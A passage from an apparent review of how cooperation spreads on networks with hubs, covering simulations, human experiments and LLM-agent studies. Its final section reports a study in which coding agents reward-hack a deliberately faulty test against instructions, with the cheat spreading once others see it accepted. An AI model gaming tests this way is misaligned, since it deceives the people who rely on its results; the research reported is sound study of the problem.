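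An approximation in the earlier version of this work, *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023), helps to show how large the disadvantage is at equal rates. For that case it reduces to

r > (N⟨k⟩² − 2⟨k²⟩) / (N⟨k⟩ − 2⟨k²⟩),

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. With 100 agents and exactly six links each, r must exceed 6.7. If the average is still 6 but the degrees are unequal enough to double ⟨k²⟩ to 72, r must exceed 7.6. With 10,000 agents, both thresholds are very close to 6. Unequal degrees are therefore a modest handicap here, and mainly one for small networks.

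Meng and colleagues explain the effect of slow hubs with a double star, which consists of two linked hubs that each have their own leaves. Cooperation usually takes over in four stages:

1. One hub becomes a cooperator.
2. Its leaves copy it, and a stable group of cooperators forms.
3. The other hub becomes a cooperator.
4. The leaves of the other hub follow.

The takeover can fail if a hub copies a single defecting neighbour before its leaves have switched. Suppose a hub with 20 leaves has just become a cooperator, and all its neighbours defect. Each leaf adopts the hub's strategy when it next updates, and the other hub keeps defecting for now. Since payoffs hardly affect copying, the hub's risk of defecting at its next update is simply the expected share of its neighbours that still defect:

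| Update rate of the hub | Risk that it defects at its next update |
|---|---|
| The same as a leaf | 52% |
| 1/k, or once for every 21 updates by a leaf | 9% |
| k, or 21 times as often as a leaf | 96% |

Slow hubs also direct more of the benefits of cooperation to cooperators. When all agents update equally often, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. This raises its average payoff by b/⟨k⟩, which outweighs the cost if r > ⟨k⟩. If a cooperator has Q more cooperating neighbours than a defector, the condition becomes r > ⟨k⟩/Q. Slow hubs keep groups of cooperators together for longer, so Q rises above 1. With six links on average and Q = 1.5, for example, the threshold for r would fall from 6 to 4.

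Slow updating increases a hub's influence whether it cooperates or defects. If payoffs don't matter, the strategy of an agent with degree k and update rate λ takes over the network with a probability proportional to k/λ. If each agent updates at rate 1/k, that probability is proportional to k². The cooperating hub of the ten-leaf star then takes over with probability 100/110, or 10/11, instead of 1/2. For the 100 founders in the network of 10,000 agents, the chance would rise from 10 to about 50 per cent. Because defecting hubs would gain just as much, slow updating helps cooperation only because payoffs favour cooperating hubs.

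Payoffs start to help a lone cooperator once r is above the threshold, but they have so little influence in these simulations that the cooperator usually disappears anyway.

Meng and colleagues say their work resolves a conflict in the literature. Studies that begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors find that scale-free networks help cooperation, while studies that begin with one cooperator find that they hinder it. The starting numbers matter, but the studies that begin with equal numbers also typically use total payoffs. Szolnoki and colleagues began every run with equal numbers, and averaging payoffs instead of totalling them was enough to remove most of the benefit of scale-free networks.

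Someone setting update rates doesn't need to follow the 1/k rule exactly. In the approximation, the required ratio falls if the agent with more links in each linked pair updates less often. A search for the best rates on several kinds of network also gave hubs lower rates and agents with few links higher ones. On large networks where every agent has the same number of links, varying the rates barely changed the threshold.

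### Hubs that never change

A hub with an update rate of zero keeps its strategy forever. Researchers often call such a committed agent a zealot. If scores don't matter and every agent can be reached through some chain of links, a single committed cooperator eventually converts everyone, under both imitation and overwriting. This happens because any agent's strategy can be traced back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on. Given enough time, every such chain ends at the committed agent.

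The committed agent's position affects only how long this takes. On a star with a committed hub, each leaf cooperates from its first update under imitation. If a leaf is committed instead, the hub has to pick that leaf out of all the leaves to copy, and the hub may switch back before the other leaves have copied it.

When both sides have committed agents, neither strategy can take over. Under imitation, the long-run balance depends on each side's share of the links held by committed agents. If one committed cooperator has 40 links, ten committed defectors have two links each, and links are otherwise random, cooperators will make up about 40/60, or two thirds, of the other agents on average. Under overwriting, commitment stops neighbours from overwriting a hub, but the hub sends its strategy no more often than any other committed agent, so the cooperators' share is only about 1 in 11.

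When agents copy according to scores, a hub's commitment to cooperating may not be enough to spread cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, a committed cooperator with 40 defecting leaves scores −40, while each leaf scores 3. Under proportional imitation, no leaf ever copies the hub, so the hub goes on supporting 40 defectors indefinitely. If 15 of the leaves cooperated at the start, the hub would score 5, and the other leaves would begin to copy it.

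Under the Fermi rule, the result depends on the intensity of selection, β. At β = 0.1, each leaf copies the hub by mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time. Every leaf that switches raises the hub's score by 3 and has no defecting neighbour to copy, so cooperation gradually takes over the star. At β = 1, a leaf would almost never make the first such mistake.

Averaging helps the hub here because its 40 losses are no longer summed, which leaves it with a score of −1. Even at β = 1, a leaf then copies the hub 1.8 per cent of the time. Averaging hurts hubs that are surrounded by cooperators, because their gains are no longer summed either.

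Commitment is more reliable for founders whose neighbours already mostly cooperate. Other agents copy these founders anyway, and commitment removes the risk that the founders switch to defection by mistake. But a committed defector on a hub will not switch either, however many of its neighbours cooperate.

A hub may not need to keep cooperating forever if agents think ahead instead of imitating high scorers. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) models agents that predict their earnings over the next few rounds. Cooperators also stop playing for a while with neighbours that exploit them, so a defector can gain by switching to cooperation. All agents revise their strategies equally often, so a lone cooperating hub with k defecting neighbours has only a 1/(k + 1) chance of revising first, or 1/11 on the ten-leaf star.

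If the ratio r is high enough, each leaf that revises before the hub switches to cooperation. The hub then keeps cooperating only if enough leaves cooperate by the time it revises, and the share required is smaller when r is higher. Dercole and colleagues calculate that at the ratio cooperation needs on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a lone cooperating hub converts the whole star slightly more than half of the time. Their examples suggest that unequal degrees help cooperation only if cooperators start on the hubs. If most hubs defect, cooperation is harder than on a network with equal degrees.

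## Newcomers that are copies, copying errors and the removal of agents

All of Gomez Portillo's newcomers defect, and half of the newcomers in the models of Poncela and colleagues cooperate. In both cases, the existing agents don't influence what a newcomer does at first. A population can also grow by copying its own members, and then the mix of newcomers depends on which members are copied.

### How many newcomers defect

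Suppose a network has 950 cooperators and 50 defectors, and each newcomer copies the strategy of one existing agent, its parent. Let d be the share of defectors, and let each cooperator be w times as likely as each defector to become a parent. The parent is then a defector with probability

P = d / (d + w(1 − d)).

Let P be the probability that a newcomer copies a defector. If a copying error gives the newcomer the opposite strategy with probability u, it defects with probability P(1 − u) + (1 − P)u.

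| Newcomer's strategy | Share that defect, no errors | Share that defect, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always defection | 100% | does not apply |
| Random | 50% | does not apply |
| Copied from a random parent (w = 1) | 5% | 5.9% |
| Copied, cooperators twice as likely to be parents (w = 2) | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Copied, defectors twice as likely to be parents (w = 0.5) | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Founders who all cooperate have a far easier task here than in Gomez Portillo's worst case, because they would never meet a defector if copying were perfect.

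Even rare errors add up, though, because later newcomers copy them. Suppose 100 cooperators grow to 10,000 agents, parents are random, and one copy in a hundred goes wrong. Only about 99 newcomers differ from their parents, but about 440 agents defect at the end. The reason is that a newcomer is more likely to defect than the average agent, by u(1 − 2d). Adding up this excess as the population grows from N₀ to N gives a defecting share of

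(1 − (N/N₀)^(−2u)) / 2,

which creeps towards one half however small u is.

Choosing parents by payoff can stop this drift. If cooperators are twice as likely as defectors to become parents, the share of defectors settles near 2 per cent at the same error rate. More generally, if the error rate is u and cooperators are w times as likely to become parents, the share settles near uw/(w − 1), as long as that value is small. If defectors are the likelier parents, a single error can spread defection through the whole population.

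Payoff-based copying gives hubs another way to influence the population. Suppose a network grows by preferential attachment from 100 founders, almost everyone cooperates, and payoffs are roughly proportional to links. The founders would be the parents of about a third of newcomers when the network has 1,000 agents, and of about a tenth when it has 10,000. If parents were chosen at random, the founders' shares would be 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

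### Copies that inherit links

Whether cooperators are more likely than defectors to be copied depends on how many links a copy starts with. In Gomez Portillo's networks, a founder outscores a new defector because the defector arrives with few links. A copy that takes over its parent's contacts doesn't have this disadvantage.

Let a copy link to its parent and to each of the parent's k neighbours with probability q, and suppose everyone else cooperates. A copy that defects by mistake collects the benefit from about qk + 1 agents. By the same arithmetic as for ordinary newcomers, the parent scores higher only if

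r > (k + 1) / (k(1 − q) − 1).

| Share of links inherited, q | Ratio needed if the parent has 10 neighbours | Ratio needed if the parent has 40 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.85 | 22 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | none is enough | 13.7 |

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.85, the faulty copy of a parent with 40 neighbours scores 105 and the parent scores 79. Being a hub no longer protects a cooperator, because its copies have almost as many neighbours as it does.

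Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, simulated a population of 100 agents that reproduce in this way. Each step goes as follows:

1. All agents play the donation game with their neighbours and add up their payoffs.
2. One agent becomes the parent of a newcomer, with probability proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff. At δ = 0.01, a lead of 70 points doubles an agent's chance.
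3. The newcomer copies the parent's strategy, with an error probability of u. It links to the parent with probability p and to each of the parent's neighbours with probability q.
4. A random agent leaves and takes all its links with it.

No agent changes its strategy during its life, so a hub can spread cooperation only by being copied. The original 100 agents also disappear quickly. After 500 steps, fewer than one remains on average, and cooperation depends entirely on their descendants.

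In the main example, r was 3, p was 0.6, q was 0.85 and u was 0.0001. The population was a dense network of cooperators for long periods, but defectors repeatedly took over briefly. Each time, the network broke into pieces, and cooperators later rebuilt it.

### Why dense networks of cooperators collapse and recover

Cooperators build dense networks under these rules because newcomers can add more links than departing agents remove. Payoffs don't affect which agent leaves, so the departing agent has an average number of links. A newcomer has about p + q × (the parent's links). In a network that averages 20 links, a newcomer needs a parent with about 23 links to match the average. Among cooperators, more links bring higher payoffs, so parents tend to have more links than average, and the network can keep getting denser.

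This makes the network vulnerable to the next copying error. A defector that inherits most of a successful parent's links earns more than the parent and lowers the payoffs of the parent and their shared neighbours. This makes it more likely to be copied than they are, so defection spreads quickly once it has started. A lone defector can still disappear, because it is as likely as any other agent to be removed.

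The links remain for a while after the cooperators disappear. When everyone defects, all payoffs are zero and parents are chosen at random, so newcomers on average have fewer links than the agents they replace. The average number of links per agent then falls towards p/(1 − q), or 4 in the example. By this calculation, the excess over 4 halves about every 230 steps, and more slowly when q is larger. Cavaliere and colleagues also saw the network fragment some time after defectors took over, with a delay that grew with p and q.

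Recovery begins when a copying error makes a defector's copy cooperate. A lone cooperator among defectors has the lowest payoff in the network, or ties for the lowest, so it is unlikely to become a parent. If it does, and its copy also cooperates and links to it, the two can help each other. The broken network makes this easier, because a small group of cooperators may have no defecting neighbours. In the simulations, cooperators formed separate clusters with no links to defectors, and the network grew back together with them.

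A lower q prevents most collapses. At q = 0.6, cooperators lived in many isolated groups where defectors could not spread far, and takeovers were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.75. But agents had few partners to help, so total payoffs were low. Total payoffs were highest close to the value of q at which the population switched most often between cooperation and defection.

Cavaliere and colleagues also derived the ratio at which cooperators outnumber defectors on average over a very long time. For weak selection, rare errors and large populations of size N, it is

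r > (3 + 3v + v²) / (2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q).

For N = 100 and q = 0.85, r only has to exceed 1.07. The population in the main example has r = 3, well above this threshold, and still collapses repeatedly. A good long-run average is therefore of little use to someone who runs a single population and needs it to work without interruption.

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, introduced a single defector while conditions slowly changed, and measured how long the defector took to disappear. The average time rose as the risk of collapse increased. An operator may therefore be able to see a collapse coming by tracking whether occasional defectors are lasting longer.

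### Linking habits that spread with cooperation

In those simulations, p and q stayed fixed. In *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, Akçay (2018) let newcomers also inherit their parents' linking probabilities. Each newcomer links to its parent, to each of the parent's neighbours with probability q, and to every other agent with a small probability. The population again has 100 agents. One agent dies at random in each step, and one in a thousand strategies changes when copied.

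The agents play the version of the game that Li and colleagues also studied, rather than the donation game. In this version, a cooperator's total cost and total benefit do not depend on how many neighbours it has.

When the linking probabilities were fixed, cooperation lasted only if random links were rare. q mattered little unless it was very high, in which case the network became so dense that defectors did well. When the linking probabilities could evolve, cooperation undermined itself. In one set of 200 runs, the probability of a random link began at 0.001, or about one random link for every ten newcomers. Cooperation soon became established in most runs. Agents with more random links were then copied more often, because nearly every extra partner was a cooperator. As random links became common, cooperators were no longer protected by dealing mostly with each other, and cooperation collapsed.

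A cost for each link could prevent this by making random links less attractive, but the results were not always good for the population:

- At moderate and high link costs, raising the benefit of cooperation first increased cooperation and then reduced it, because a larger benefit made random links worth having again.
- In some cases the population cooperated more but was worse off on average than a less cooperative population without link costs.
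- In the donation game, link costs did not save cooperation at all. If a link to a cooperator brings more than cooperating and maintaining the link cost together, agents still gain from adding links. If it brings less, the cost has already wiped out the gain from cooperating.

Akçay found that cooperation could survive along with high payoffs if q was fixed at a high value and links had a cost. Each random link then does more harm to an agent's descendants, because they are likely to inherit the link and its cost. An operator who controls how agents connect can more simply keep random links rare and prevent successful agents from spreading looser linking habits.

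### Removing the lowest earners

Agents leave at random in both of these models. An operator could instead remove the agents that earn least. In *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, Miller and Knowles added this kind of removal to the 2008 model of Poncela and colleagues, in which newcomers prefer to link to high earners. Each time the network reached 1,000 agents, they removed a fixed percentage of the agents, starting with the lowest scorers, along with any agents left without neighbours. The network then grew back to 1,000.

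Pruning 2.5 or 5 per cent of agents at a time worked best. At 2.5 per cent, 25 agents leave and newcomers replace them in two or three rounds. Pruning more risks also removing well-connected cooperators, while pruning 0.1 per cent had no benefit. Pruning helped mainly when the temptation T was above 1.6. Below that, unpruned networks did better, because new defectors keep arriving in pruned networks.

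The founders' strategy hardly mattered in pruned networks. At T = 2.2, with 2.5 per cent pruned at a time, all ten runs with three defecting founders and most runs with cooperating founders reached a high level of cooperation, unlike the unpruned runs described earlier. A run could still fail to reach that level within 2,000 rounds. With defecting founders, the share of runs that became cooperative exceeded 95 per cent only when the simulations lasted 20,000 rounds.

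Miller and Knowles also paired runs that differed only in their founders. Without pruning, the run with cooperating founders ended with more cooperation in 151 of the 178 pairs that did not tie. With 2.5 per cent pruning, it did so in 143 of 240 pairs, so cooperating founders may still have had a small advantage. With 5 per cent pruning, it did so in 129 of 240 pairs, which could easily be chance.

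Pruning works because the lowest earners are mostly defectors surrounded by other defectors. They score zero, and pruning removes the oldest agents first when scores tie, so defecting founders are removed once they have nobody left to exploit. Newcomers then link to agents that earn something. If two linked cooperators were the only agents among 1,000 with any payoff, they would together receive about a sixth of all new links.

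Miller and Knowles then removed the same numbers of agents at random, as a control. Cooperation was lower than with selective pruning, and the percentage removed no longer affected it. The founders' strategy still did not matter, which is unsurprising because random removal soon eliminates the founders. Compared with no removal, random removal lowered cooperation in networks with cooperating founders but raised it in networks with defecting ones.

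Other simulations started from random networks that had already formed. Pruning led to nearly the same level of cooperation whether all, half or none of the agents cooperated at the start. In several thousand simulations, no cooperative network returned to widespread defection.

Pruning raises cooperation even when newcomers do not prefer high earners. In their minimal model, Miller and Knowles let newcomers attach at random. To choose which agents to remove, they drew ten at random, marked the lowest earner, and repeated this until they had marked 2.5 per cent of the population. This method is simpler because an operator could use it without ranking everyone. Cooperation rose with either kind of founder, and rose further when newcomers also preferred high earners. Pruning did not create larger hubs in the randomly grown networks, so the improvement must have come from cooperators being better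 grouped together.

With selective pruning, a population may not need a cooperative seed. This conclusion depends on several features of the simulations, most importantly that half of the newcomers cooperate. If every founder and newcomer defects, there are no cooperators for pruning to favour. Copying errors could supply a few, as in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, but at an error rate of 1 per cent a population of defectors would produce only one cooperator per hundred copies, and these cooperators would rarely meet.

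The simulations also use the weak game, where a cooperator loses nothing when exploited. In the donation game with c = 1, a new cooperator with two defecting neighbours scores −2 and would be removed before any defector that scores 0. With b = 3, a cooperating founder with 40 neighbours, of whom only 10 cooperate, scores −10, so pruning would remove it too. Two linked cooperators with one defecting neighbour each score 1 and would survive, so pruning might still work, but neither paper tests it in this game. An operator could avoid the problem by ranking agents by what they contribute to others, if the operator can measure that.

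### When hubs disappear

Pruning leaves high earners in place, and these are often hubs. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, examined what happens without the hubs. He grew networks of 5,000 agents by preferential attachment, removed some agents, then ran the weak game on the rest, with half of them cooperating at the start.

Removing up to 6 per cent of agents at random made no visible difference to cooperation. Removing the 150 agents with the most links (3 per cent of the total) reduced the final number of cooperators by 87 per cent at a temptation of T = 2. At lower temptations the damage was smaller when only a few hubs were missing. The network began to break into separate pieces when roughly the best-connected 2.8 per cent of agents had been removed, close to the point where cooperation was lowest.

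Perc's experiment shows how much cooperation depends on the links that hubs provide. The game began after the removals, with random strategies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an established group of cooperating hubs fails.

Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013), in *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, removed agents while the game was running. In each round, one of 5,000 agents left and a newcomer with a random strategy took its place, while the total number of links stayed the same. They compared random removal with removal of the largest hub, and random attachment with preferential attachment:

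| Agent removed each round | Newcomers attach at random | Newcomers attach preferentially |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Less cooperation | Cooperation holds up best |
| Largest hub | Least cooperation | Much less cooperation |

Even the best combination produced less cooperation than a network that never changed. Agents removed at random are rarely hubs, and preferential attachment builds up the hubs that remain. If hubs keep failing, for instance because they carry the most traffic, preferential attachment cannot replace them fast enough.

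Gomez Portillo suggests that agents in growing networks could age and die without greatly changing the conditions for cooperation. He infers this from his finding that founders need only modest extra income from their links, so no single giant hub is essential. He did not simulate deaths, and the results on targeted removal suggest that his inference holds only if agents are equally likely to die regardless of how many links they have.

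Changes to links can reduce cooperation even if no agent leaves. In *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, moderate random changes to the links of a network grown by preferential attachment greatly reduced cooperation. When links changed as often as agents reconsidered their strategies, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanished. Pruning therefore helps by removing the right agents, and turnover alone does not help a network that already cooperates well.

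### When hubs switch by mistake

A hub can also start to defect while remaining in the network. A copying error affects an agent only when it joins, and a new agent has few links unless it inherits many. An error that can occur at any time will eventually affect a hub, and Gomez Portillo's models leave out this risk.

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, studied copying errors on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of four links each. Agents updated their strategies by the Fermi rule, and at each update the strategy flipped with a fixed probability. On scale-free networks, the payoffs were equivalent to a donation game with r = 5.

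Without errors, each scale-free network tended towards either full cooperation or full defection. When 20 per cent of agents cooperated at the start, 407 of 500 runs ended in full defection and 93 in full cooperation. When 80 per cent cooperated at the start, an average of 97 per cent of agents cooperated at the end. With a 1 per cent error rate, the average share of cooperators was about 47.5 per cent from either starting level.

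The errors are as likely to turn a defector into a cooperator as the reverse. They harm cooperation because they break up groups of cooperators and, above all, turn cooperating hubs into defectors. At a 1 per cent error rate, a network with ten important hubs loses one of them to defection about every ten rounds.

Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to errors. When one update in a hundred goes wrong, cooperation on a scale-free network can fall from almost full to less than half. On networks where everyone had the same number of links, the same error rate lowered cooperation from 58 to 41 per cent if links were random, and from 55 to 28 per cent on a grid. But those networks were tested with a much lower temptation to defect and much stronger selection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs.

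A hub that switches to defection does more immediate damage than one that disappears. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and a hub has 100 cooperating neighbours with a few other links each. If the hub leaves, each neighbour's score falls by 2. If it defects, each neighbour's score falls by 3 and the hub's own score rises from 200 to 300, which gives its neighbours a strong reason to copy it. The hub will not copy a cooperator and switch back until many of its neighbours have stopped cooperating. An operator who notices such a hub should restore its strategy, or remove it if that isn't possible, before its neighbours start copying it.

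## Whether AI agents imitate each other, and what hubs do in experiments

In the simulations, a cooperating hub spreads its strategy because its neighbours see its high score and copy it. People who played the same kind of game on a network with hubs did not copy high-scoring neighbours in this way. AI agents do copy each other in some experiments, but the best evidence is about cheating and comes from networks without hubs.

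### People on a network with hubs

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, split 1,229 Spanish school students between two networks and had both groups play the weak game for money at the same time. The 625 students on a grid had four neighbours each, while the 604 on the other network had between 2 and 16, and only a few had many. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units per neighbour and defecting against a cooperator paid 10, so the temptation T was about 1.43. In every round, each student chose one action towards all neighbours and then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

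Cooperation started near 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 and then slowly to about 30. The curves for the two networks were almost identical. When the same students played again with neighbours that changed every round, cooperation was low from the start, though by then they had already played 51 rounds.

Differences in earnings did not predict what a student did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected responded less clearly, and if anything they cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

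People who behave like this respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, so a hub influences them no more than any other neighbour does, however much it earns. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the result with a model based on behaviour seen in earlier experiments. In that model, the structure of the network neither helped nor hindered cooperation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed a separate experiment with 400 people on grids and also reported cooperation well below what the theoretical models predict. A later reanalysis of the two large networks, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), explains the students' choices by selfishness and a wish to do what others do, which also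 leaves no role for copying high earners.

The experiment did not fully test the hub mechanism, because the students saw their neighbours' earnings per link and so could not see a hub's large total. The researchers chose this measure to avoid revealing how many neighbours anyone had. In simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues, agents that compare average earnings also cooperate little at this temptation, so the low cooperation on the second network is no evidence against the models that use totals. The students also ignored the earnings they could see, which is more damaging to those models.

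The largest hubs had only 16 neighbours, and there were too few of them to measure their behaviour well. Nobody made the hubs cooperate at the start. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to networks that the experimenter imposes. Experiments with groups of up to 20 people suggest that networks can help cooperation when players choose their own partners.

### Language models in the same experiment

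*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on language models, using the same two networks, the same payoffs and the same per-link display of earnings. The instructions called the two actions green and brown to make a model less likely to recognise a famous game and answer from memory.

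The researchers first tried nine freely downloadable models on the grid. Cooperation varied widely between models, and even between a model and a version of it with altered alignment training. They then ran the model that behaved most like the students, a version of Llama 4, on both networks. The table compares how often individual students and agents cooperated over the whole game.

| Network | Students, average | Agents, average | Students, standard deviation | Agents, standard deviation |
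|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

The agents' cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, and it was again similar on both networks. The researchers picked the model for its fit to the grid data, which partly explains the match on the grid. The second network is the fairer test, and hubs made little difference there too.

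The agents reached this outcome by a different rule from the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely students and agents were to cooperate again after cooperating, given the share of neighbours that had cooperated. On the grid, the two typically differed by about 40 percentage points, and this gap shrank to about 26 points when a fifth of the agents chose at random. Students and agents on the grid also differed after defecting. As the share of cooperating neighbours rose, their likelihood of cooperating moved in opposite directions.

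Because the rules differ, a good match on one network is weak evidence of how the same agents would behave on another network or in a growing population. The large differences between models matter just as much to an operator, because a result obtained with one model may not hold after an upgrade to the next.

### Prosocial and selfish hubs

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how norms can spread among AI agents when they imitate an influential agent, or role model. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) tested influential agents. Fifty agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds on a network grown by preferential attachment, in which each new agent linked to two others. The network stopped growing before the game began. Each agent ran on a small Llama model with three billion parameters and was prompted with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types.

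Qiu then changed the personalities of the five agents with the most links. In one version all five were "consuls", whose prompt describes them as sensitive to others' needs and keen on harmony. In another they were "commanders", whose prompt stresses control, success and efficiency. With consuls on the hubs, both partners cooperated on 67.5 per cent of links in the main run, compared with 28.0 per cent when commanders were on the hubs.

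The increase from 28 to 67 per cent compares the best hubs with the worst. With random personalities on the hubs, the rate was 43.8 per cent, so prosocial hubs added about 24 points. The benefit was smaller in the other runs:

| Network | Random hubs | Prosocial hubs | Selfish hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% (+23.7) | 28.0% (−15.8) |
| 50 agents, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% (+13.9) | 36.8% (−19.7) |
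| 50 agents, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% (+5.6) | 27.5% (−21.7) |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% (+20.9) | 31.0% (−15.0) |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% (+15.3) | 38.8% (−7.4) |

Prosocial hubs helped and selfish hubs did harm in every run. But the gain from prosocial hubs varied by a factor of four across three runs on networks of the same size, and in two of those three, selfish hubs did more harm than prosocial hubs did good.

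Much of the effect may come from the hubs' own links. By Barabási and Albert's formula, the five best-connected agents in a network of this size would be on roughly two fifths of the 96 links. If the agents on those links went from never cooperating with each other to always doing so, and nothing else changed, the overall rate of mutual cooperation would rise by about 40 percentage points, which is the whole difference between the two kinds of hub.

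The actual hubs were probably less extreme. When agents played in pairs, those with the eight "feeling" personalities, such as consuls, cooperated 76 per cent of the time, and those with the eight "thinking" ones, such as commanders, 22 per cent. So some of the rise probably came from other agents that changed their conduct. They had two ways to respond to a hub:

- Each agent's prompt stated what share of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this line, mutual cooperation on the network with hubs fell from 42 to 23 per cent.
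- Each agent also saw its partner's personality type. Agents without a personality of their own tended to cooperate with "feeling" partners and defect against "thinking" ones, so a hub could attract cooperation through its label alone.

Neither of these is imitation as the growth models define it. The agents' personalities stayed fixed, and their prompts did not include other agents' scores. A commander next to a successful consul could cooperate more often, but it could not become a consul and pass that personality on. That would limit a founding group's influence in a growing network, where most late newcomers have no link to a founder.

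Qiu also did not give the same five personalities to poorly connected agents, so the experiment does not show how much placing them at hubs added. Hubs did not consistently help cooperation either. In all three runs with random personalities, the Llama agents cooperated less on the network with hubs than on one where every agent had four neighbours. Agents built on a Gemma model cooperated more on the network with hubs, but much less than the Llama agents overall.

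### Agents that barely respond to incentives

Agents can imitate high earners only if they change their behavior when something else earns more. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five commercial models do this, using a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p that everyone loses their remaining units. The group does best when players contribute nothing if p is below one half, and a total of exactly 20 units each if p is above it. At p = 0 there is no risk to avert, so a player who contributes loses money and gains nothing.

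The table shows how much an agent contributed on average when all six ran on the same model. The first column uses the standard instructions. The other three use neutral wording and tell the agent that only its own payoff matters.

| Model | Standard, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0.1 | Own payoff only, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
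| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the standard instructions, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk (p = 0) as at any other level. Once the goal was explicit, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why an agent contributes at p = 0.1, but not at p = 0.

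Three of the models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which choice had the higher average payoff, but their contributions hardly changed. An AI agent might likewise recognise that a cooperating hub earns more than it does and still not change its behaviour.

The agents responded to each other. In games with five scripted partners, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. This resembles the students, who reacted to their neighbours' actions and ignored the payoffs. But some agents contributed less when their partners were generous. Next to five Grok 4.20 agents, which contributed far more than their share, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also contributed less, mostly because they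 stopped once the pool was full. In the donation game, a neighbour's help never becomes unnecessary in this way, so free-riding on a generous hub might be less common there or take another form.

### Copying that an operator carries out

Strategies can also spread without any agent deciding to imitate, if an operator keeps the best earners and builds new agents from them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied strategies passed from one generation of language-model agents to the next. According to a summary by Huynh and colleagues, cooperation evolved differently depending on the underlying model. Huynh and colleagues also describe two follow-up studies from 2026. Celiktemel and colleagues found that evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. Willis and colleagues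 found that imitating high earners led larger groups to selfish outcomes.

Huynh and colleagues calculated how such selection would affect their five models. They took the payoffs from games whose groups mixed two models and applied the Fermi rule to a simulated population. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, groups then reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the operator had picked a model at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, which always contributed almost exactly its fair share.

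Everyone in a group shares the same pool, so whoever contributes less always ends up with more than the others. Only a comparison across groups can show that groups whose members contribute fairly do better. An operator who ranks agents against their direct partners and copies the winners may therefore select for free-riding, even if every agent would be better off without it.

### How a cheat spreads

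The strongest evidence that AI agents copy each other comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, so any agent that passed it had cheated.

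The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, where an agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round. In most of them, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. A single cheat that the record marked as accepted was enough to change what most agents did:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
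| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

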